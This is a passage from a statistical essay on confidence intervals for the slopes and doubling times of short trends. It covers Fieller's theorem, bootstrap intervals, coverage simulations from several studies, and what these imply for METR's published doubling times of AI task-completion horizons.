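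For the six AI models, the margin is 71% of the estimated slope for the t interval and 41% for the percentile interval with raw residuals, so the upper ends for the doubling time are 13.7 and 6.8 months. The percentile interval is 58% as long as the t interval for the slope, but only 35% as long for the doubling time. Almost all of the difference in length for the doubling time is at the slow end, where a small change in slope has a larger effect. Raising the slope from 0.073 to 0.083 shortens the doubling time by 1.7 months, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.26 shortens it by less than five days.

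### Which bootstrap intervals carry over

An interval method respects a transformation if converting the data before computing the interval gives the same answer as converting the interval afterwards. The percentile and expanded percentile intervals respect the conversion from slope to doubling time exactly when every bootstrap slope is positive, because taking reciprocals then only reverses the order of the sorted list.

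A BCa interval for the doubling time nearly matches the one obtained by converting the slope's BCa interval. In going from slope to doubling time, the bias correction changes sign and the two quantiles swap places, as they should. The acceleration should also change only in sign, but the leave-one-out formula gives it a slightly different size for doubling times because the reciprocal is nonlinear. In the running example, this difference is typically about 0.02, much less than the acceleration estimate's random error of about 0.06.

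The basic and studentized intervals don't carry over. If the analyst studentizes the doubling time with its delta-method standard error, the statistic for each resample is

t* for the doubling time = −(t* for the slope) × (b*/b)

The extra factor b*/b makes the statistic larger in magnitude when the resampled slope is steeper than the original and smaller when it is flatter. In the six-model version with known scatter, studentizing the doubling time gives an interval of about 3.0 to 7.0 months. Studentizing the slope and then inverting gives 2.7 to 8.0 months, which is the exact interval in this case.

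Studentizing the slope and taking reciprocals at the end works better than studentizing the doubling time, because the distribution of the doubling time's t statistic depends on c, which the analyst has to estimate.

### When the slope interval includes zero

With four AI models, the fitted slope is still 0.25, but its standard error is 0.119. Only two degrees of freedom remain, so the t multiplier is 4.30 and the slope interval runs from −0.26 to 0.76 doublings per month. This interval includes zero and some negative slopes, which would mean the quantity is shrinking.

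The reciprocals of these slopes form two separate ranges. Positive slopes up to 0.76 give all doubling times of 1.3 months or more, and negative slopes down to −0.26 give all halving times of 3.8 months or more. A slope of zero means no change. The data are therefore consistent with doubling every 1.3 months, doubling once a century, or slow decline.

Someone who inverts the two endpoints gets −3.8 and 1.3 and may report the range between them. The correct set is the values outside this range, because the range includes impossibly fast doubling times close to zero and leaves out the estimate of four months.

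The set is still informative because it rules out doubling times shorter than 1.3 months. *Estimating distances from parallaxes* (2015) makes the same point about stars. Noise can produce a zero or negative parallax, which is a reasonable measurement and helps to determine the distance, even though the distance itself cannot be negative. An analyst who is certain that the quantity is growing can drop the halving times and report a doubling time of at least 1.3 months with no upper limit. Alternatively, one can report the growth rate, which has an ordinary interval, here −3.2 to 9.2 doublings per year.

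Readers can use R² and the number of points to check whether the slope interval includes zero. It does if R² is below about 0.90 with four points, 0.66 with six or 0.33 with twelve. The four-model version has an R² of 0.69, so its interval includes zero, even though the fit might look respectable on a chart.

### How percentiles hide the problem

Resampling raw residuals in the four-model version produces no sign of a problem. The four residuals are so small that no assignment of them to the four dates produces a slope below about 0.05, so every bootstrap doubling time is positive and none exceeds about 21 months. The percentile interval, roughly 2.4 to 12 months, looks usable.

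Rescaling the residuals corrects the bootstrap standard error, but taking percentiles of the slopes' reciprocals causes a new error. If the slopes follow a bell curve, 1.8% of them are negative. Their reciprocals are negative too, so sorting the doubling times puts them next to the fastest growth, whereas sorting the slopes puts them next to the slowest growth, where they belong. The 95% percentile interval for the doubling time is 1.8 to 22 months, but taking percentiles of the slopes and then inverting gives 2.1 to 61 months.

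With more noise, the range stops making sense. If the scatter were 1.02 doublings instead of 0.8, 5% of the slopes would be negative, and the percentiles of the reciprocals would be −21 and 32 months. That range includes a doubling time of zero but excludes very slow growth, which the data can't rule out.

Discarding the negative slopes doesn't help. In the four-model version with rescaled residuals, it gives 2.1 to 22 months, still far short of 61. Discarding results also wastes data when an analyst has many trends, or many stars. *Estimating distances from parallaxes. II* predicted that 80% of the objects in the *Gaia* catalogue would have either a negative parallax or a relative error above 0.2. Luri, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Gaia Data Release 2*, argue that such measurements contain valuable information.

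The safe procedure is to take quantiles of the bootstrap slopes and check their signs before converting them to doubling times. If the lower quantile is zero or negative, the confidence interval for the doubling time has no upper limit.

### Fieller's theorem

Edgar Fieller developed the general theory of such sets for ratios of two normally distributed estimates and stated it in full in 1954. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) restates the theorem and proves it geometrically. Fieller tested every possible value of the ratio instead of approximating its distribution. If ρ is the true ratio, the numerator minus ρ times the denominator has an average of zero. Dividing that difference by its standard error gives a t statistic, and the confidence set contains every ρ for which the statistic is close enough to zero.

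A doubling time is the special case with a numerator of exactly 1. A value ρ belongs to the set when

|1 − ρb| ≤ t × |ρ| × SE

Dividing by |ρ| gives |1/ρ − b| ≤ t × SE, so ρ belongs to the set exactly when the slope 1/ρ belongs to the t interval. Fieller's method therefore gives the same answer as inverting the slope endpoints. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality:

(b² − t²SE²)ρ² − 2bρ + 1 ≤ 0

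If b² is larger than t²SE², the slope differs significantly from zero and the solutions form the interval between the two roots. If b² is smaller, the solutions lie outside the roots, as in the four-model version.

For general ratios, the set can also be the entire number line. This happens when the data are consistent with the numerator and denominator both being zero, since any ratio is then possible. It can't happen for a doubling time, because the numerator is always 1, so the inequality fails at ρ = 0.

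Franz gives an example from a published experiment in which the denominator of a ratio was only just significantly different from zero. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498 for the ratio, while all the other methods tried gave upper limits below 10.

### Why no finite interval can always work

Fieller's method sometimes gives an interval without an upper limit, which is unavoidable for a method with 95% coverage. Suppose the true slope is 0.0001, a doubling time of 10,000 months. No realistic amount of data could distinguish this from a slope of 0.00001, a doubling time of 100,000 months, or from a slope of zero. Because the datasets look alike in all three cases, a method with 95% coverage has to include each of these doubling times, and longer ones too, in about 95% of them. A method that always gives a finite range cannot do that.

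Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved that for a class of problems that includes ratios of regression coefficients, no interval can have both a finite average length and a guaranteed coverage above zero. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, stress that a larger sample doesn't remove the problem if its size is fixed in advance.

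Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, extended the result to a wider range of problems and showed that assuming a nonzero denominator doesn't help, because the denominator can still be arbitrarily close to zero. Better approximations and bootstrapping can't help either if they always produce finite intervals.

These theorems concern the worst case over all possible true slopes, so they don't imply that a percentile interval has poor coverage when the slope is 11 standard errors from zero, as in the running example. Franz's limit of one third is meant to exclude slopes that are too close to zero relative to their standard errors, but it is too high for the shortest trends, because the slope interval includes zero once c exceeds 0.23 with four points or 0.31 with five.

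Assuming a minimum growth rate does give a finite range. An analyst who is sure that the quantity doubles at least every five years can cap the interval at 60 months, but that cap comes from the assumption, not the data. For some ratios, even a known minimum isn't enough. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) considers intervals that extend equally far on both sides of a ratio of averages. Suppose the denominator averages twelve yes-or-no observations, each with at least a 20% chance of a yes. There is up to a 7% chance that all twelve are no, which would leave the ratio undefined, so no finite interval of this form can guarantee more than 93% coverage.

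Luri and colleagues recommend a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior distribution for the unknown distance. The choice of prior matters because the data can't exclude extreme values. In the four-model version, if the scatter is known, the observed slope is one ninth as likely under no growth as under a doubling time of four months. The likelihood therefore levels off above zero for very long doubling times, so the prior determines the shape of the posterior's tail, and a uniform prior over all doubling times would give an infinite total probability. Ghosh and colleagues found that priors with slowly declining tails gave more reliable distances than priors with faster-declining tails when the relative error was large.

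### Bootstrapping a ratio

Von Luxburg and Franz reject bootstrapping a ratio directly because this always gives finite intervals. Jiunn Hwang's 1995 method avoids the problem by bootstrapping Fieller's t statistic and then solving the quadratic inequality. For a doubling time, this means bootstrapping the studentized slope and inverting the slope's confidence interval.

Using different upper and lower quantiles of Fieller's statistic can produce odd confidence sets that are unbounded on only one side. Von Luxburg and Franz therefore recommend symmetric quantiles. Inverting a slope interval avoids this problem even with unequal quantiles, because an interval that includes both negative and positive slopes always gives a set that is unbounded in both directions.

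In their simulations with samples of 20 to 1,000 and a nominal level of 90%, both Fieller's and Hwang's methods came close to the intended coverage for normal and exponential data, though Fieller's was slightly too cautious and Hwang's intervals were slightly too short. Coverage fell below 20% for both methods when the data had infinite variance. They recommend Fieller's method over any bootstrap unless the data have such extreme tails. Franz also found that Hwang's method covered the true value slightly too rarely with fewer than 15 observations. A bootstrap therefore has little advantage over inverting the t interval for a short trend.

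### Reporting only the finite intervals

Omitting doubling-time intervals that have no upper limit, which analysts may be reluctant to publish, changes the coverage of those that remain. Tsao (1998) proved that, under some conditions, the coverage of the finite intervals alone can fall to zero in the worst case, and confirmed that this applies to Fieller's sets.

Suppose many groups study trends using the six-model dates, know the scatter, and publish only when the slope interval excludes zero. If the true slope is 0.05, a doubling time of 20 months, about 12% of the groups publish, and 77% of the published intervals contain the true value. If the true slope is 0.01, about 5% publish, and only 20% of the published intervals contain it. With the original slope of 0.25, almost every group publishes, so the selection has almost no effect on coverage.

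Publishing only the slopes whose confidence intervals exclude zero also exaggerates the speed of growth. A fitted slope must be at least 0.125 in size for its interval to exclude zero, so every published doubling time is at most eight months, even if the true one is 20.

### Speed-ups and forecast dates

Two other common summaries of a trend are ratios with an uncertain numerator. One is the factor by which progress has sped up, the late slope divided by the early slope. Suppose an analyst splits the running example into two halves of six AI models and finds slopes of 0.20 and 0.30. The doubling time seems to have fallen from 5.0 to 3.3 months, a speed-up factor of 1.5. If the pooled scatter is still 0.8 doublings, each slope has a standard error of 0.064. Fieller's method, which Dufour shows is exact for ratios of regression coefficients with normal errors, gives an interval of 0.63 to 5.9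 for the speed-up factor, so the data are consistent with both a slowdown and a nearly sixfold speed-up. If the early slope were below 0.147, the confidence set would be unbounded.

Estimating the date on which the trend line reaches a given level also means dividing by the slope. In the running example, the fitted line takes 20 months after the last release to rise by five doublings. Fieller's 95% interval is 14 to 29 months, which extends 6 months below the estimate and 9 above it. This interval is for the line, and the date on which an individual AI model reaches that level is less certain.

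## Coverage measured in simulation studies

Many of the coverage rates given so far come from formulas for normal errors or from theory for large samples. A simulation study counts how often an interval contains the true value, and can do so for any kind of error and any sample size. Most published simulations concern means and correlations. Few concern slopes, and even fewer use samples of under 20 points.

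### How a coverage simulation works

1. Choose the true slope, the dates and a distribution for the errors.
2. Draw a set of errors, build a dataset and compute the interval, with all its bootstrap draws.
3. Record whether the interval contains the true slope and, if it misses, on which side.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and report the shares.

Coverage measured from R repetitions is an estimate with standard error √(p(1 − p)/R), where p is the true coverage. For a coverage of 95% and 1,000 repetitions, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points, which gives a margin of about ±1.4 points. The margin is 2.1 points with 400 repetitions and 0.4 with 10,000. Thus 1,000 repetitions are easily enough to distinguish 90% coverage from 95%, but not 94% from 95%. It is harder to measure whether the intervals miss equally often on each side, because a miss rate of 2.5% on one side has a margin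 of 1.0 point with 1,000 repetitions, which is large compared with the rate.

Comparisons between methods are more precise when researchers apply every method to the same datasets. Suppose that in 3% of 1,000 datasets, only one of two methods produces an interval containing the true value. The difference between their coverage rates then has a standard error of about 0.55 percentage points, compared with almost 1 point if each method had its own datasets.

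Hesterberg got much more precise estimates with a different technique. In normal data, a sample's mean is independent of the deviations from it. For each set of deviations, the simulation can therefore use the normal curve to calculate the chance that the interval misses the true mean. It then averages these chances instead of counting hits and misses. This increased accuracy 9.6-fold with five observations and more than 500-fold with 160.

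The same technique works for a trend slope with fixed dates and normal errors, because the fitted slope is independent of the residuals. If the interval reaches a distance l below the fitted slope and u above it, its chance of containing the true slope is

Φ(l/τ) + Φ(u/τ) − 1

where τ is the true standard deviation of the fitted slope. In the running example, an interval that reaches 0.04 in each direction counts as 0.93 of a hit. An analyst can use this to check a bootstrap method on the exact dates of a real trend with a modest number of repetitions.

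### Simulations for means

Hesterberg compared seven types of confidence interval for the mean of normal and exponential data. For most sample sizes, he simulated 10,000 samples and drew 10,000 resamples from each. For normal data, the ordinary t interval and the studentized interval did very well, even in the smallest samples. The percentile and basic intervals did poorly because of narrowness bias and a multiplier that was too small.

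Exponential data have a long right tail, and all seven intervals fell entirely below the true mean too often. Most fell entirely above it slightly less often than they should. The studentized interval did best by a wide margin. The percentile interval did worse than the ordinary t interval up to about 34 observations and better beyond that. The table gives the sample size each interval needs for its miss rate on each side to be between 2.25% and 2.75%.

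| Interval for the mean of exponential data | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| Studentized | 101 |
| t interval, shifted to allow for sample skewness | 220 |
| Expanded percentile | 2,235 |
| Percentile | 2,383 |
| Ordinary t | 4,815 |
| t interval with bootstrap standard error | 5,063 |
| Basic | over 8,000 |

These rankings do not carry over to slopes. If the dates are evenly spaced and the errors are independent with the same distribution, the errors' skewness cancels out in the slope estimate. The t interval for the slope therefore misses equally often on both sides at any sample size, even with exponential errors.

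With unevenly spaced dates, the t interval for a slope misses more often on one side than the other, but the imbalance is smaller than for a mean. Let s be the skewness of the estimate. To a first approximation, the t interval for a mean misses too often on one side by (s/6)(2z² + 1)φ(z), where z is 1.96 and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. A slope's error is uncorrelated with the estimated scatter, so the corresponding term is (s/6)(z² − 1)φ(z), about a third as large. If the errors were exponential and the dates were spaced as in the uneven version, a slope would need about 750 points to meet the standard in the table, compared with almost 5,000 for a mean.

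The percentile interval also loses its large-sample advantage. For a slope with fixed dates, its imbalance is about twice that of the t interval, and both shrink at the same rate, so a longer trend never makes the percentile interval the better of the two.

Hesterberg's comparison measures how often intervals miss the true value, but not how long they are. *Bootstrap confidence intervals: A comparative simulation study* (2024) measured both for five interval methods, applied to means and standard deviations. The studentized interval again had the best coverage, but some samples, especially small ones, gave extremely long intervals. The five methods performed about equally when the comparison used median length, but the studentized interval came last when it used average length, and the study recommends avoiding it. That advice seems too strict for someone with a single trend, who would easily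 notice an absurdly long interval but couldn't tell from the output that an interval was too short.

### Samples of four to sixteen

Zrimšek and Štrumbelj (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty*, reviewed about 35 earlier simulation studies before running their own. They found that researchers most often recommend BCa, mainly on theoretical grounds, although some studies had found it poor in small samples. Only seven studies included a double bootstrap, which calibrates an interval with a second level of resampling, and it did at least as well as the other methods.

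Four of the reviewed studies concern regression, and two of these used samples of 13 and 15. One estimated elasticities and flexibilities, which describe how demand and prices respond to each other. It compared bootstrap intervals with the delta method and Fieller's method for ratios, so it is closer to the doubling-time problem than most simulations. The delta and Fieller methods did slightly better than the percentile and BCa intervals. The other study found that a double bootstrap did better than the percentile interval. Both studies used 90% intervals and only 500 repetitions, which gives each coverage rate a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points, so the slight advantage of the delta and Fieller methods may be due to chance.

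Zrimšek and Štrumbelj simulated samples of 4 to 256 observations from populations that ranged from uniform to log-normal, with 10,000 repetitions and 1,000 bootstrap draws. They would have reached the same conclusions with 100 draws, but 10 draws gave noticeably worse intervals. They estimated means, medians, standard deviations, correlations and two extreme percentiles, but not regression slopes.

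The next table shows how often each method failed a fairly lenient standard. Coverage had to be between 92.4% and 97.3% for a 95% interval, and within an equivalent range for a 90% interval.

| Interval | 8 observations | 16 observations | 32 observations | 64 observations | Means only, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double bootstrap | 50% | 58% | 52% | 10% | 25% |
| Normal, with bootstrap standard error | 81% | 76% | 56% | 29% | 48% |
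| BCa | 89% | 69% | 63% | 35% | 46% |
| Percentile | 78% | 77% | 63% | 32% | 49% |
| Studentized | 72% | 81% | 76% | 66% | 17% |
| Basic | 100% | 94% | 85% | 79% | 49% |

Zrimšek and Štrumbelj recommend the double bootstrap as the best single method. It has a clear advantage with 64 or more observations, but with 8 or 16 it failed at least half the time. When they averaged the size of the coverage errors for each endpoint separately, the simple normal interval did better than the double bootstrap in samples of 4, 8 and 16. The percentile interval had the largest average error of the eight methods with 4 and 8 observations, and BCa had the largest with 16. Extreme percentiles and standard deviations, which are especially hard to estimate, account for much of that average error.

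For means only, they also counted the cases in which one method was clearly better than another. With eight observations, the t interval was clearly better than the double bootstrap in 4 of 36 cases and clearly worse in 4. With 16 observations it was better in 8 and worse in 13, and with 64 it was better in none and worse in 12. There is therefore little reason to replace the t interval at the sample sizes of most short trends, even for means of skewed data.

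Of the estimates the paper tested, the correlation is the closest to a slope, since both describe how two variables move together. With four observations, every bootstrap method failed to give an interval for the correlation because some resamples contained the same point four times. Case resampling of a trend line fails for the same reason. With eight observations, the double bootstrap performed poorly, and the standard formula for correlations did clearly better in all six cases. With 16, the formula no longer had a clear advantage. The paper also reviews an earlier study of normal data, in which BCa intervals for a correlation covered the true value about 94% of the time with 10 observations and 93% with 20.

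### Simulations for slopes

In *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals and Coverage Probabilities of Regression Parameter Estimates*, Hall and Mayo (2008) tested BCa intervals for a slope fitted to ten points. (This is Matthew Hall, not Peter Hall, who developed the theory of bootstrap intervals.) For each of five error distributions, they generated 1,000 datasets with normally distributed x values and used case resampling. All five distributions were symmetric, but some had long tails. The most extreme was the Cauchy distribution, whose variance is infinite.

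The simulations compared least squares with methods that give outliers less influence. One of these, least absolute values, minimises the sum of the distances from the points to the line instead of the sum of their squares. Another fits a line through every pair of points (45 lines for ten points), discards the lines that fit the whole dataset worst, and averages the rest.

With 1,000 bootstrap draws, coverage for all the methods was between 90% and 98%. Least squares had the lowest coverage, generally below 95%, while coverage for least absolute values was generally above 95%. The higher coverage came with longer intervals. Hall and Mayo summarised each method by the range from the 2.5% quantile of its lower endpoints to the 97.5% quantile of its upper endpoints. With normal errors, this range was 41% wider for least absolute values than for least squares.

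Least squares coverage of 90% or more is slightly better than the 88% calculated earlier for a ten-point percentile interval with raw residuals, probably because the erratic slopes from case resampling lengthen the interval.

McCarthy and colleagues tested slopes under much harder conditions. Their 48 scenarios had between 32 and 256 points, with a straight, exponential or cubic relationship between x and y. The x values were normal or log-normal, and the noise was normal, log-normal or increased with the distance of x from zero. They compared their calibrated percentile interval with ten others at a nominal level of 90%, using 500 repetitions.

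| 90% interval for a slope | Average distance from 90% coverage, all 48 scenarios | Same, in the 31 scenarios where the calibrated interval fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated percentile | 3.8 points | 5.0 points |
| Best robust standard error | 5.8 points | 7.7 points |
| BCa | 8.9 points | 10.4 points |

Even the best method had real coverage errors, because with 500 repetitions, random error alone would make the measured coverage of an exact 90% interval miss 90% by only about 1.1 points on average. The calibrated interval fell short of 90% in 31 scenarios, but in 27 of those it still had higher coverage than every alternative. Its average length was 1.39, compared with 1.16 for the other methods once McCarthy and colleagues had excluded two that performed very badly.

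They then repeated the comparison with real data on 119,983 criminal offences. They treated the slopes from the full dataset as the true ones, drew 10,000 random samples of 500 offences, and computed 90% intervals from each sample. Most methods covered the slopes between 85% and 92% of the time, and only the calibrated interval was consistently above 90%. The other methods averaged 87.0% for the effect of earlier time in jail, which has a strongly curved relationship with sentence length, so fitting a straight line to a curved relationship can reduce coverage even in samples of 500.

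Nanayakkara and Cressie (1991) proposed a confidence interval for a slope that allows the error variance to change with x. In their simulations, its coverage was fairly accurate when the x values were fixed and evenly spaced and the errors were normal. Wilcox (1996), in *Confidence intervals for the slope of a regression line*, extended the simulations to random x values and to non-normal x values and errors. Wilcox also tested four bootstrap methods, and only a modified percentile bootstrap had reasonably accurate coverage in every situation simulated. A regular technology trend most resembles the evenly spaced, normal case, where the 1991 method was fairly accurate without a bootstrap.

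The loss of coverage from ignoring unequal variance depends on where the noisy points are. The University of Virginia Library's *Bootstrapping Residuals for Linear Models with Heteroskedastic Errors Invites Trouble* compares case and residual resampling in datasets of 250 points, with x values spread evenly between 1 and 5 and scatter that grows with x. In a direct calculation for this design, coverage with residual resampling falls only to about 93.8% if the scatter is proportional to x, and so five times as large at x = 5 as at x = 1. It falls to about 90.3% if the scatter is proportional to x², and so 25 times as large.

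The loss is small because the slope depends on both ends of the trend, and the average scatter lies between the scatter at the two ends. The loss is greater when most of the information comes from one noisy point. In the uneven version of the example, doubling only the scatter of the AI model at month 0 reduces the t interval's coverage to roughly 85%.

### Growth rates in epidemics

Epidemiologists also fit exponential growth to short series. Their simulations address the possibility that errors accumulate from one observation to the next, which the studies above leave out.

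Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, simulated 400 epidemics with random infections and recoveries and a true doubling time of about nine days. Ma then fitted two standard growth curves to the case counts and computed 95% intervals for the initial growth rate, using likelihood theory rather than the bootstrap. The intervals contained the true rate 43% of the time with the logistic curve and 65% of the time with the Richards curve, which has an extra parameter for how growth slows down. The simulation error is at most five percentage points, far too small to explain these shortfalls.

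The fits treated every deviation from the curve as an independent error in counting cases. But in a real epidemic, a chance cluster of infections in one week leads to more infections in every later week. Ma calls this process error. It changes the whole path of the epidemic, so the counts can lie close to a smooth curve with the wrong growth rate.

Ma points out that coverage improves when only a small fraction of cases is reported, because under-reporting adds independent counting errors, which the intervals do account for. In an earlier paper, Ma, Dushoff and colleagues (2014) found that the logistic and Richards curves both estimated growth rates accurately from case counts up to the peak of an epidemic, but that the Richards curve gave better coverage when observation errors were small.

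Accumulating errors do similar damage to a trend line. Suppose that in the running example each AI model's error equals the previous one's error plus a new independent shock. Such a sequence is called a random walk. A shock now moves every later point, so its effect on the slope depends on the sum of the later points' distances from the average date:

slope error = Σ(shock at point i × Σⱼ≥ᵢ dⱼ) / Σdⱼ²

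For twelve evenly spaced points, this makes the slope's true standard deviation 3.9 times the standard error that least squares typically gives. A fit with a residual standard deviation of 0.8 would give a standard error of 0.022 doublings per month, when the correct figure is about 0.088. The 95% t interval would contain the true slope only about 40% of the time, close to Ma's result for the logistic curve. None of the three resampling methods would reveal the problem, because they all assume independence.

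If the errors follow a random walk, an analyst should work with the eleven changes between successive points. Their average estimates the slope, and an ordinary t interval for that average has correct coverage if the shocks are independent and normal. With shocks sized to match the example, the interval runs from 0.065 to 0.435 doublings per month, which is a doubling time of 2.3 to 15.5 months, compared with 3.3 to 5.0 months for the usual interval. Real trends probably lie somewhere between independent errors and a random walk, and twelve points give little information about where.

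An assumption about the amount of scatter can also ruin coverage. Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number*, studied the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Common software estimates this number from short windows of daily counts and assumes that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Real counts usually vary more. The coverage of a nominal 90% interval is then approximately

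2Φ(1.645/√φ) − 1

where φ is the true variance divided by the assumed one. In 1,000 simulated epidemics with φ = 1.5, coverage was 82%, and with φ = 6 it was 50%, as the formula predicts. The sample size doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data would not help. Methods that estimated the extra variance from the data came close to 90%, with a slight shortfall that was smaller for windows of 14 days than for windows of seven.

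Least-squares trend fitting already estimates the scatter from the residuals, so it avoids this mistake. But the formula also gives the approximate large-sample coverage whenever a standard error is too small by a known factor. A nominal 95% interval has about 88% coverage if its standard error is 20% too small, and about 67% if its standard error is half the correct size.

### Why the studies disagree

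| Study | Estimate | Sample size | Repetitions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesterberg | Mean | 5 and up | 10,000 at most sizes | Studentized interval best for exponential data; t and studentized both very good for normal data |
| *A comparative simulation study* | Mean, standard deviation | Small to large | – | Studentized interval best on coverage, worst on average length |
| Zrimšek and Štrumbelj | Six statistics, no slopes | 4 to 256 | 10,000 | Double bootstrap best from 64 observations; no method reliable at 4 to 16 |
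| Hall and Mayo | Slope, symmetric errors | 10, 25 and 100 | 1,000 | BCa coverage of 90% to 98%, lowest for least squares |
| McCarthy and colleagues | Slope, curved relationships, unequal variance | 32 to 256 | 500 | Calibrated interval best, BCa 8.9 points from target on average |
| Wilcox | Slope, unequal variance | – | – | Only a modified percentile bootstrap accurate throughout |
| Ma | Epidemic growth rate | Weekly counts | 400 | Coverage of 43% and 65% for 95% intervals |
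| Němcová and colleagues | Reproductive number | 7 and 14 days | 1,000 | Coverage of 50% to 82% for 90% Poisson intervals |

The studentized interval ranks first in some studies and near the bottom in others, largely because the studies tested different statistics. Hesterberg tested only means. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj found that the interval failed their lenient standard in only 17% of the experiments on means, the lowest rate of any method, but in every experiment on extreme percentiles. Hesterberg also used the simple formula for the standard error of a mean, whereas Zrimšek and Štrumbelj estimated each resample's standard error with a further bootstrap, which can give very small values by chance. The standard error of a trend slope has a formula too, so in this respect Hesterberg's results are the better guide for slopes.

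BCa intervals for slopes look acceptable with ten points in Hall and Mayo's study but poor with 32 or more points in the study by McCarthy and colleagues, whose samples came from much more difficult populations. Hall and Mayo's true relationship was a straight line, their errors were symmetric with the same distribution at every point, and their x values were normal. Many of McCarthy and colleagues' scenarios combined a curved relationship with log-normal x values, so a few extreme points largely determined the slope. A technology trend with evenly spaced dates and no visible bend is closer to Hall and Mayo's data, while one with two isolated early points is closer to the harder scenarios.

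The large coverage errors that Hesterberg found for the t interval come from skewed data, but evenly spaced dates remove most of the effect of skewness on a slope. Ma found much larger errors, caused by dependence between observations, which even spacing does not remove.

### Misses on each side

Zrimšek and Štrumbelj assessed each endpoint separately because opposite errors on the two sides can cancel out in the overall coverage rate. By doing the same, Hesterberg found that when intervals for exponential data miss, they are usually too low.

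The coverage rates from McCarthy and colleagues and from Hall and Mayo combine misses on both sides of the true value. Hall and Mayo's summary ranges give some indirect evidence that the two sides are balanced. For least squares with normal errors, the range extended 2.12 below the true slope and 2.11 above it. Symmetric errors should produce this balance, so it is little evidence of balance when errors are skewed.

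For an unevenly spaced trend with skewed errors, the analyst would have to run a new simulation with the actual dates. It should record how often the interval lies entirely above the true slope and how often it lies entirely below. With 10,000 repetitions, each miss rate near 2.5% has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect an imbalance that matters.

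## What the findings imply for published AI doubling times

METR's published interval for the AI doubling time is probably somewhat too short if readers take it as a range for the underlying pace of progress, because it leaves out the scatter of AI models around the trend line. Percentile intervals also undercover when analysts resample only ten to twenty AI models, but that result doesn't apply to METR's trend, because METR resamples test tasks and keeps the AI models fixed.

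### What METR resamples

METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled human needs for it. For each AI model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length, and the model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR then fits the trend line to the horizons.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, an earlier version of METR's study, calculated the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap over task families, tasks and attempts. A family is a group of similar tasks, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. The procedure works as follows:

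1. Draw task families at random, with replacement.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each task drawn, draw from the AI models' recorded attempts.
4. Refit every AI model's success curve and then the trend line, and record the doubling time.
5. Repeat many times and take the interval from the spread of the doubling times.

Task families need their own level in the bootstrap because two tasks from the same family carry less information than two unrelated tasks. For example, an AI model that can make a 3×3 crossword can often make a 5×5 one too.

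Every repetition contains the same AI models and release dates, so an AI model that is unusually good for its release date stays unusually good in every resample. The bootstrap therefore simulates giving those AI models a new test. METR likewise describes its intervals as showing how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks.

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of 212 days, with an interval of 171 to 249. For AI models released since 2023, METR's older suite of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211. Its next suite, Time Horizon 1.1, gave 131 days for the same period, with an interval of 107 to 161, based on 11 leading AI models and 228 tasks.

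### The sample of tasks

The percentile interval's small-sample problems now depend on the number of tasks and families. The original suite had 97 tasks from 46 families in HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks. It also had 66 very short software tasks in five families and seven research-engineering tasks of eight hours each. With 40 to 80 normal observations, a percentile interval for the mean covers the true value about 94% of the time, so having about fifty families should not put coverage far below the nominal level.

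Resampling at several levels can even make the interval too long. Suppose a benchmark's score is a simple average over many families with two tasks each, which is close to HCAST's ratio of tasks to families. The differences between family averages already include variation between tasks, so resampling tasks within each family counts some of that variation twice. If scores vary as much between families as between tasks in the same family, the bootstrap standard error is about 8% too large. If tasks in the same family are no more alike than any others, it is 22% too large.

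Luck between attempts adds much less uncertainty to a model's average score than the choice of tasks does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, describes six attempts at each task and gives an example from GPT-5. On tasks that take a human 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the chance of success on the mixed tasks is 50%, luck accounts for only about 8% of the variance in the average score after six attempts. The other 92% comes from which tasks are in the suite, so even a thousand attempts at each task would hardly narrow the confidence interval.

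Only long tasks can distinguish between the most capable AI models, and they are the weak point of METR's task suite. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take a human at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR measured human times for only five of the 31. The extra tasks helped lower the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But the next AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already close to the top of the new suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite.

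A bootstrap can't fully make up for a shortage of long tasks. If an AI model solves nearly all the long tasks in the suite, every resample consists mostly of tasks it has solved, and none contains the harder tasks that would show where it begins to fail. The upper end of the confidence interval then depends mainly on the shape of the fitted curve.

### Errors that tilt the line

Noise from the choice of tasks is larger than the scatter on a chart suggests, because all the AI models are tested on the same tasks. If the long tasks happen to be easy for AI models, the measured horizons of all the recent models rise together, while GPT-4's barely changes. This makes the trend line steeper, but the points stay just as close to it.

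METR's published intervals for individual horizons imply that the choice of tasks gives each AI model's horizon a standard error of about 0.5 doublings. If these errors were independent, they would give the slope a relative standard error of 8% at most, but the doubling-time interval of 107 to 161 days implies about 10%. The errors of neighbouring AI models must therefore be correlated, with much less correlation between the early and late ends of the trend. Errors correlated in this way tilt the fitted line, and an ordinary t interval would miss most of this tilt because it estimates uncertainty from the residuals.

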